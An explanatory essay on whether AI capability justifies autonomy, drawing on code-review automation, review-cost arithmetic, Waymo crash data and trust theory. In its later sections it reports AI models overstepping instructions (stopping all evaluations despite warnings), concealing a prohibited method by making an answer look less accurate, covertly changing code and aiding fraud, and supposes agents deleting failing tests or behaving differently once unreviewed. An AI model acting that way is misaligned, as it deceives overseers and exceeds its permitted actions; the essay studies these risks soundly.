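# Whether greater capability justifies greater autonomy for AI systems

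## What is being decided when an AI system is given more autonomy

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions such as editing files, running code, searching the web and sending messages. The developer or the company that uses the agent usually decides how much it may do without a person's approval. They face this decision again whenever a better model appears.

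Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix faults in its own software. The agent takes a bug report and proposes a change to the code, and an engineer either approves the change, which puts it into the live product, or sends it back. The agent's supplier then releases a stronger model, which solves 95 of the company's 100 test tasks, up from 70 with the old model. The engineers have a long queue of proposals to read. The company has to decide whether to let the agent put its changes into the live product without an engineer's approval.

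Real companies are in this position. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the rise, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that lets some changes go live without human review. *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a version now used for changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves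 some caution, but the practice is clearly not rare.

"Letting the agent act alone" can mean more than one thing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between handing over work, review and decisions. The company in the example handed over the work long ago. It could now hand over the review by having a second AI program check each change, and still require an engineer's signature before anything goes live, or it could hand over the signature too. The leading AI developers have themselves made only part of this handover. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, but senior staff at these companies still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

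### Basic terms

It is easy to argue past one another about the company's choice, because several different properties all pass for "how good the agent is".

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and developers usually measure it by the success rate on test tasks. In the example, that rate is 95 out of 100.

Reliability concerns when an agent succeeds or fails and how bad its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the idea from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and split it into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, by which they mean only that failures stay small. A reliable agent in the example fixes the same bug each time it is asked, still fixes it when someone rewords the report, and flags fixes that are likely to be wrong. When it fails, it breaks a button rather than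 the customer database.

A bit of arithmetic shows why a success rate cannot stand in for this. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of the company's tasks. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails on the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance on every single task. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task across repeated runs. Agent A scores a perfect 1 and agent B scores 0.36. The company could find out which bugs agent A always fixes and stop reviewing those. With agent B it can never tell in advance which fix will be the bad one. (An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, which is a good reminder that consistency is no substitute for capability either.)

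Alignment is whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. If the company instructs the agent to make a failing test pass, an aligned agent repairs the fault, while a misaligned one might delete the test, perhaps only when no engineer will look. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which allow a system to behave in some harmful way, from propensities, which determine whether it would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave alignment out of their measure, since an agent that deletes the failing test every time is consistent but misaligned.

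Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps, and authority is what the company permits it to decide or do. An agent that works through twenty bug reports overnight without asking anyone a question has a lot of autonomy. Its authority might include changing the live product but not opening the payroll system. If it could only produce proposals, it would have just as much autonomy but very little authority. Security engineers have long tried to limit authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing agents.

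Oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, interrupt or reverse what a system does. In the example, an engineer can read a change, refuse it, stop the agent halfway and restore yesterday's version. In monitoring, people or other software record and check the system's behaviour, during or after its work. The company keeps a log of every command, a program scans it, and an engineer reads a sample on Fridays. With monitoring alone, the company may not learn until nine in the morning that the agent deleted a database at three. For this reason, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts human oversight as meaningful only if people can both watch agents in real time and override them when necessary.

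In principle, oversight can also make up for some lack of alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that a system perfectly aligned with its developer would stay controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also control an unaligned one. Whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable system is disputed.

### Five levels of autonomy

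Autonomy comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed scales for it since Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale here, naming each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The company's agent at this level |
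|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; gets help on request | An engineer writes the fix and the agent suggests lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work; can take over at any time | Engineer and agent divide the bug list and swap tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but does not take over | The agent plans and writes the fix, and asks which approach the engineer prefers |
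| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent writes and tests the fix; an engineer approves its release |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; has only an emergency off-switch | The agent releases the fix itself |

On this scale the company is at level 4 and is considering level 5. There are options in between, because level-4 agents can differ in how many actions need approval. Anthropic reduced that number for its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026. Claude Code had by default asked the user before individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, for most subscribers, an automated check would now allow safe actions and block risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live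 systems themselves.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They illustrate this with one model that has the same computer, tools (web browsing, running code, writing documents) and request at every level. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work, with the user keeping the data analysis. At level 3, the agent does the research but checks with the user which literature to explore further. At level 4, it comes back only for things like a missing password or approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it just delivers the report. These are sketches rather than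 an experiment, so they show that one model can run at any level, but not how well it would do at each. Even a weak agent can run with no supervision if its task is simple and narrow enough.

Not every scale separates autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents Feng and colleagues' five levels alongside an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy rises with the system's generality. Feng and colleagues deny that autonomy increases automatically as models improve, though a reader of the earlier scheme could easily conclude that it does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying by risk the agents that companies build in-house, adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

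Developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability only up to a limit, as the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy shows. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a threshold of success. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level, so an agent that needs constant correction will rank near the bottom whatever its designers intended. Capability therefore limits the level at which an agent does acceptable work, and the developer chooses that level or a lower one. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which a given agent may run. In practice, users may give a model much less autonomy than it can handle, a gap that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls a "deployment overhang".

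RADAR shows the design decision in practice at Meta, which sets its coding agent's authority separately for each runbook, a set of stored instructions for one type of change. A runbook can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents in the live product, had few reversals and few rejections by people, and were numerous enough to judge. A statistical model then scores each new change for risk. Runbooks with a strong record may release changes from the safest 50%, others only from the safest 20%. A second AI model reads the code and sends anything doubtful to a person. Some code is off limits, each runbook has a daily cap, and approved changes wait before going live so that an engineer can still reject them. Because permission depends on each runbook's record, which a capability score does not measure, Meta will block a change from a runbook with a history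 of reversals while allowing an identical change from another.

Adams and colleagues report that engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. But Meta built RADAR to pick out low-risk changes, which should have caused less trouble under any reviewer. The figures suggest that the sorting works, but the company in the example can't infer from them whether its agent could safely release the difficult changes as well.

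### Necessary but not sufficient

Much of the disagreement about cases like this depends on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one the outcome requires, and a sufficient condition is enough to produce the outcome on its own. For example, a bank's safe-deposit box often has two locks, one for the customer's key and one for the bank's. The customer's key is necessary to open the box but not sufficient, because the bank's key is also needed.

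Both sides agree that autonomy requires capability. If the company's agent cannot write working code, no amount of logging makes it sensible to let it release changes. The dispute is over whether capability is enough. An agent that solves 95 tasks out of 100 might still delete inconvenient tests, leave no usable record of what it did, or cause damage for which nobody at the company has to answer.

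### Three positions

The performance view holds that good enough evidence of outcomes is sufficient to justify extending autonomy. If the agent's changes break the product no more often without an engineer's approval than with it, the company should let the agent release them.

The separate-conditions view is that capability is necessary, but the company must also show alignment, monitoring and accountability, each with its own evidence, so a higher test score does not make up for a missing log.

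On the reserved-decisions view, people should keep some authority whatever the performance evidence shows. The company might let the agent release every bug fix but still require a person to decide whether to close a customer's account or loosen the controls on the agent.

The reserved-decisions view rests partly on values, and no measurement will settle those. A good deal of the rest depends on three questions of fact:

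- What does a track record prove? The company has months of approved changes on file, but they come from the old model, with an engineer checking every one.
- Do reliability and alignment rise with capability? If they do, the jump from 70 to 95 is good news about everything the company cares about, and if they don't, it is news about the test tasks only.
- Does oversight work? An engineer who approves the two-hundredth proposal of the week without really reading it adds delay and very little safety, and then the company gives up less than it seems to by letting the agent act alone.

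## The case that performance evidence should be enough

People who think performance evidence should be enough argue that withholding authority from an AI system is also a decision. If the system would make fewer harmful mistakes than the person it would replace, they say, whoever withholds the authority is responsible for the additional harm. For example, a software company that requires an engineer to approve every change pays for the engineer's time, and its customers put up with known faults while the fixes wait for approval. The company loses money, but in a hospital or on a road the result is injuries and deaths, and the victims never learn that a machine would have prevented them.

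Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to the highest stakes in February 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, quotes a New York Times interview in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although society will need time to adapt. Most people's instinct runs the other way, towards keeping a person in charge exactly where lives are at stake. But a small difference in error rates hardly matters when the task is choosing a restaurant, and it matters a great deal when the task is spotting a heart attack. As Mills describes the thinking of Amodei and others, people would be irrational, and perhaps even wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Amodei doesn't extend this to everything. He has also said that people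 will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse, and Anthropic points to his many public remarks in favour of human control. (Rival executives attacked the idea of a handover in November 2026, mostly on grounds that belong to the reserved-decisions view.)

### When review pays

A simple rule shows why a better system weakens the case for checking its work. It is a deliberate simplification, which treats every error as equally costly and assumes that a reviewer only ever removes errors. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error, L the loss from each error that gets through, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one output. Review then prevents an average loss of e × d × L per output, so it pays only if

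e × d × L > c

Suppose that a faulty change costs the software company $1,000 to find and undo once it is live, that an engineer catches 60% of faulty changes, and that reading one change takes $60 of the engineer's time. The old model failed 30 of the 100 test tasks and the new one fails 5. If those failure rates carry over to real work, the sums look like this:

| Error rate (e) | Loss prevented per change (e × 0.6 × $1,000) | Cost of review (c) | Net gain from review |
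|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (old model) | $180 | $60 | $120 |
| 10% (break-even) | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| 5% (new model) | $30 | $60 | −$30 |
| 1% | $6 | $60 | −$54 |

Reviewing the old model's changes cost much less than the damage it prevented. With the new model, at 200 changes a week, the company would spend $12,000 a week on review to prevent $6,000 of damage. An engineer who objects that a broken product is as bad as it ever was is right, since L is $1,000 in every row, but errors are now too rare to justify spending that much to find them.

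The rule doesn't favour autonomy in every case. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L), so if each error cost $500,000 instead of $1,000, review would be worth its cost until the agent made fewer than one error in 5,000 changes. Higher stakes then call for more review, which seems to contradict Amodei, but the two are consistent if the reviewer can also do harm. Suppose an engineer catches 60% of the new model's faulty changes, which is 3 in every 100 changes, but also turns 4% of the sound ones into faulty ones, which is 3.8 in every 100. Review now makes the product worse even if the engineer works for free, and because the damage grows with the stakes, higher stakes strengthen the case for doing without that reviewer.

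### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were testing whether experts predict better than formulas long before modern AI. Meehl (1954), in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared two ways of making a prediction about a person. In the statistical method, a fixed formula combines facts such as test scores, age and previous convictions. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgment. Meehl gathered about twenty studies in which researchers had tried both methods on the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a trainee would pass a course. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

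By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly a hundred such comparisons, almost all with the same result. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* describes one that bears directly on the review rule, in which Leli and Filskov (1984) had clinicians identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly, experienced clinicians 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. In another condition, the clinicians also saw the formula's answer and were free to use or ignore it. That helped, but the experienced clinicians still reached only 75% and the inexperienced ones 68%, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had always given the formula's answer.

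The formula's error rate was 17%, and it rose to 25% after experienced clinicians reviewed its answers. If the clinicians corrected half of the formula's mistakes, they must also have changed about a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Meehl thought an expert should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that this person has just broken a leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that experts left to themselves find far too many such exceptions. Experts also give different answers to the same case on different days, which a formula can't do.

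The advantage is smaller than these examples might suggest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The two methods were roughly level in many of the studies, and the experts were clearly ahead in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. A tie still favors the performance view, because the formula costs almost nothing to run. The type of task limits this evidence more. The formula and the expert answered one fixed question, and somebody could later look up the right answer. Meta's risk model for code changes does that kind of job, but the literature on clinicians lends much less support to an agent that decides for itself which files to open and which commands to run.

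Medicine also offers a reply to the complaint that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that psychiatrists have used lithium for decades without being sure why it steadies mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because trials show that they work, and it has abandoned others that had a persuasive explanation but turned out not to help. London concluded that regulators and hospitals should ask first for evidence of accuracy, and that demanding an explanation could harm patients if it made the system less accurate. But he added that the evidence has to concern the particular task for which doctors will use the system, and that they shouldn't use it for anything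 else.

### The price of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Groves (2017) examined how much better than a person a machine should be before it takes over a job, using self-driving cars as the example. They compared allowing the cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, under many combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly every case over fifteen years and in every case over thirty, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

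Few of the lives saved in Kalra and Groves's model of self-driving cars are saved because the early cars are safer. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all the driving, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths. The large savings depend on releasing the cars early, because they then spread sooner and, in the model, become very safe sooner. That advantage would disappear if a permissive policy led to a few notorious crashes and the public turned against the technology. Kalra and Groves recognised that people might not accept machines that were only slightly safer than human drivers and still killed people.

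The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made the same case with real data in late 2025. He analysed crashes over nearly 100 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that he found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had on the same roads. Slotkin argued that doctors would end a clinical trial early with a result like this, as they sometimes do when treated patients are doing so much better that it would be wrong to withhold the treatment from everyone else. The comparison is fair as far as the size of the effect goes, but trials assign patients to treatment at random, and nobody randomly assigned these miles to Waymo or human drivers. How much that matters depends on how researchers calculate the human crash rate.

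### Waymo's crash record

The newest figures, which Waymo (2026) released on 24 September, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for most of them, with Austin and Atlanta contributing the rest. Waymo gives these rates, counting every crash that its cars were part of, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
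|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and the last row about 180 where it predicts just over 1,000. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, 86% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Injury crashes that involved no other vehicle or road user were 97% rarer (2 against an expected 72), and those between vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer (15 against 404). The smallest reduction was 48%, in front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169).

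The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways, count only passenger vehicles, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, they also raise the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo staff, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The method can't adjust for the time of day, because no suitable data on human mileage exist.

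All of these are reasonable choices, but Waymo made them. Zipper (January 2026) reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that independent researchers remained unconvinced. One of them, the engineering professor Henry Liu, said he had yet to see an unbiased, transparent analysis.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. It used Waymo's published mileage. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas people report perhaps half of their crashes to the police. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the description of every reported crash of a highly automated car, 736 after exclusions, and judged that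 a reasonable person would not have called the police about 78% of them. Based on the remaining crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two studies report very different injury crash rates but almost identical reductions. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 per million miles and the rate for its own cars at 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Teoh and colleagues put the two rates at 1.49 and 0.28, a reduction of 81%. Even if Waymo's higher rate for its own cars is compared with the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate is about 55% lower. The exact percentage depends on the benchmark, but it is hard to find a benchmark that reverses the result.

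The estimated reduction in crashes is less stable city by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, only 35% in San Francisco, and a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. Some of the difference arises because the IIHS percentages cover crashes of all severities. Much of the rest arises because Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is more than five times the one IIHS used.

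Independent critics raise several other problems:

- **Empty cars.** A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their sample of crashes were empty. A rough correction is possible. If the empty cars' crashes had involved a possible injury as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would still have been about two-thirds below the human one.
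- **Deaths.** The researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. The calculation also sets crashes that a Waymo car was part of against deaths, and a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle. Counting vehicles on both sides, the human figures from Teoh and colleagues imply nearly three fatal crashes over that distance. Two against three settles nothing, and Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone.
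- **Remote staff.** People in call centres help Waymo's cars when these run into difficulty. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that no safety claim is complete without saying how much of this help there is. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry standards. The crash figures therefore describe cars and remote staff together, and they can't show how the cars would do alone.
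- **More driving.** Robotaxis may be so pleasant that people travel more, and Zipper argues that total crashes could then rise even if each mile is safer. At Waymo's present rate, though, every human mile would have to turn into more than five robotaxi miles before injury crashes returned to their old number.

Insurers have a stake in whether this evidence is enough, and they don't yet agree. According to the advocacy group NetChoice, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than against drivers of modern cars with automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping. The second figure is useful because it removes the advantage of having a newer car, but Swiss Re did the work with Waymo. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an association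 of American insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

This evidence leaves little doubt that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where it has operated. Waymo's record is the best evidence for the performance view. By the company's own estimate, requiring a person at the wheel of each of its cars would have led to about 841 more crashes with injuries.

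### Double standards and distrust

Some critics are not satisfied even when self-driving cars perform much better than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Supporters of the performance view answer that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. A seventeen-year-old can get a driving licence after a short test, with no driving record, and join the same population whose average the critics consider too low a standard. Supporters also argue that if the choice is between self-driving cars and current human drivers, it doesn't matter that an ideal driver would do better than both.

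That answer is right about how safe a machine needs to be, but weaker on how much evidence is needed to show that it is that safe. An examiner can learn a lot from a twenty-minute driving test of a seventeen-year-old, because millions of earlier learners had much the same mind and eyes. Someone who can give way at a junction will also recognise a flooded road, but software that handles the junction superbly may not. Zipper mentions self-driving cars that drove into flood water, and one that went through a scene where police had their guns drawn. Liu estimates that about 95% of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements (moments when the automation hands over control or stops working) happen in situations that people find routine. A software fault also affects every car that runs the software, not just one, as a bad driver does. It is therefore reasonable to hold both to the same safety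 standard but test the machine for longer.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and choose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They forgave the human's errors more easily than the model's smaller ones.

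Supporters of the performance view see this as a bias to correct, and they have a good case where harm is concerned. Watching the agent break something doesn't change its error rate, and if the manager then hands the work to a colleague who breaks things twice as often, customers are worse off. But distrust also has consequences. Teoh and colleagues cite two crashes, one by an Uber test car in 2018 and one by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A little human control may therefore be worth having because it increases acceptance, although it does not improve accuracy.

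Some of this distrust is sensible. The Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb. A human driver would probably have stopped. One such event barely changes an error rate, but it reveals a kind of failure that the error rate did not show, and engineers and regulators would be foolish to ignore it. California's regulators also concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened, which gave the public a separate reason to distrust the company.

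### What the view has to assume

The review rule depends on a good estimate of e. Outsiders can estimate it for Waymo because federal rules require crash reports and the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. Other operators of driverless cars publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash, and on the performance view these operators have not yet earned any autonomy. IIHS's president, David Harkey, doubts that the current data collection system could keep track of a large expansion, even by Waymo. Crash records also can't justify the first driverless mile, because no driverless record exists yet. Waymo accepts this and uses a safety case to decide whether its software is safe enough to release, then checks that decision against the crash record.

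The view also holds only if L has a ceiling. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the agent's errors cost the software company $1,000, as before, but one in 100 wipes out customer data and costs $500,000. The average loss per error is now $5,990. At an error rate of 5%, review prevents about $180 of damage per change, three times its cost, so the company should keep its reviewers. The company could easily miss this, because the agent makes about 40 errors a month and there is a two-in-three chance that none is the expensive kind. A manager who estimated L from such a month's records would get $1,000 and dismiss the reviewers.

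Driving suits the performance view partly because the damage from one crash has a natural limit. Many cars can still fail at once when they run the same software, as happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck and blocking major junctions. The damage from an agent with broad access to a company's systems has no natural limit, but the company can create one with backups, narrow permissions and caps on how many changes go live in a day. RADAR's daily caps at Meta help to limit damage in this way. Limiting L makes the rule much safer to follow.

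Finally, the test has to resemble the actual use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described a model that had learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in those records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed intensive care. The software company could make a similar mistake if its 100 test tasks come from old bug reports, about code that engineers had written or approved. Once the agent releases its own changes, more and more of the bugs it has to fix will be in code that no engineer has read.

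## The case that capability is necessary but not sufficient

People who hold the separate-conditions view can accept nearly everything in Waymo's crash record. They object that a success rate covers only the occasions when someone recorded the outcome. A company deciding how much authority to give an agent also needs to know how the agent tends to behave when nobody is recording, how much damage it could do, whether last year's evidence still applies, and who will be accountable for the result. A separate argument supports each of these requirements, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

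### Skill and character

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) tried to explain why a manager trusts one competent subordinate and not another. They divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and thought that each could vary without the others. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager might trust an engineer with a difficult calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much someone wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

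Ability can even count against someone who lacks the other two. A dishonest bookkeeper who can barely reconcile an account will steal clumsily, but one who understands the accounts better than the auditors do may never get caught.

For an AI system, ability corresponds to capability, and benevolence and integrity together come close to alignment. The comparison requires software to have stable tendencies in how it acts, but not feelings. Benevolence and integrity are worth separating because an agent can serve its user too eagerly. Anthropic gives examples in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation on a server, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another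 time, an earlier version used a prohibited method to get the answer to an estimation question. Instead of admitting this, it reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

Anthropic is fairly confident that such behaviour was a misguided attempt to finish the user's task, not the pursuit of a hidden goal. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the model had plenty of ability and something like benevolence towards its user, but it fell short on integrity. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found related failures when leading models acted as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. Some models covertly changed code, some helped users commit fraud, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies come from experimental scenarios, so they don't establish how often a company's own agent would do such things, but they do show that a model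 capable enough for the job can still behave this way.

A bad disposition will often show up as bad outcomes, as supporters of the performance view reply, but it can also make the measured outcomes look better. Suppose the software company got its figure of 95 out of 100 by counting the tasks on which all tests passed, and in six of those 95 the agent had deleted the failing test instead of fixing the fault. The true error rate is then 11%, not 5%. On the earlier figures, review pays for itself when the error rate is above 10%, so the company would dismiss its reviewers when it should have kept them.

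A more careful count would reveal the deleted tests, but not an agent that behaves well while engineers review its changes and differently once they stop, because every recorded outcome comes from the period of review. Capability scores don't measure how common this behavior is among current models, so finding out requires other evidence.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as apparently the best-aligned that Anthropic had released, yet rates its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so makes a much worse event more likely later. For example, it might undermine safety research or plant flaws in code that a future model could exploit.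 The rating doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

Anthropic explains in the system card how both findings can be true. A seasoned mountaineering guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and that guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. The extra danger can outweigh the extra care. Capability raises the risk from a model in three similar ways:

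- A capable model can do more damage when it does act badly, particularly if it is as good at cybersecurity as Mythos Preview.
- It often chooses methods that an ordinary user would not expect, so a casual glance at its work reveals less.
- It is useful with more autonomy and wider access, which tempts its users to watch it less closely.

Because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, Anthropic's own staff used it widely, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and admits that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them. Mythos Preview looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every test that isolated the model's tendencies. Anthropic therefore attributed the added risk to the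 model's greater capability and the new uses it made possible.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this pairing of best alignment and greatest risk one of the most important statements in the system card. But the comparison proves less than it may seem to, because a client is still safer with the seasoned guide on any given climb. The extra danger comes from the choice of climb, and with AI the people who deploy the model make that choice. A company could give a stronger model the same tasks and supervision as the previous one and be safer. Few will, since they pay for the stronger model to give it harder work.

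Anthropic's risk assessment allows for this. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately and calls them the two pillars of its estimate. The alignment pillar is how likely the model is to make an attempt, and the evidence includes alignment audits, pilot use inside the company, checks on training data and experience with earlier models. The monitoring and security pillar is how likely an attempt is to get past the safeguards, and the evidence is how they work, how much activity they cover and how well they have done in tests.

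A rough formula puts the pillars together with the stakes:

expected harm = N × a × s × H

Here N is the number of tasks, a is the chance that the model misbehaves on any one of them, s is the chance that the misbehaviour gets past the safeguards, and H is the harm when it does. Better alignment reduces only a. As an example with invented figures, suppose a new model misbehaves a tenth as often per task as the old one, and its users respond by giving it a hundred times as many unsupervised tasks, some of them more sensitive. The safeguards stay the same, so s can be left out of the comparison.

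| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misbehaviour per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | ÷ 10 |
| Unsupervised tasks | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | × 100 |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 10 | 100 | × 10 |
| Harm per case (old model = 1) | 1 | 5 | × 5 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 500 | × 50 |

Expected harm grows fiftyfold even though the new model misbehaves a tenth as often. Keeping harm at its old level would require the model to misbehave on only 1 task in 500,000, or the safeguards to stop 98% of the misbehaviour they now let through.

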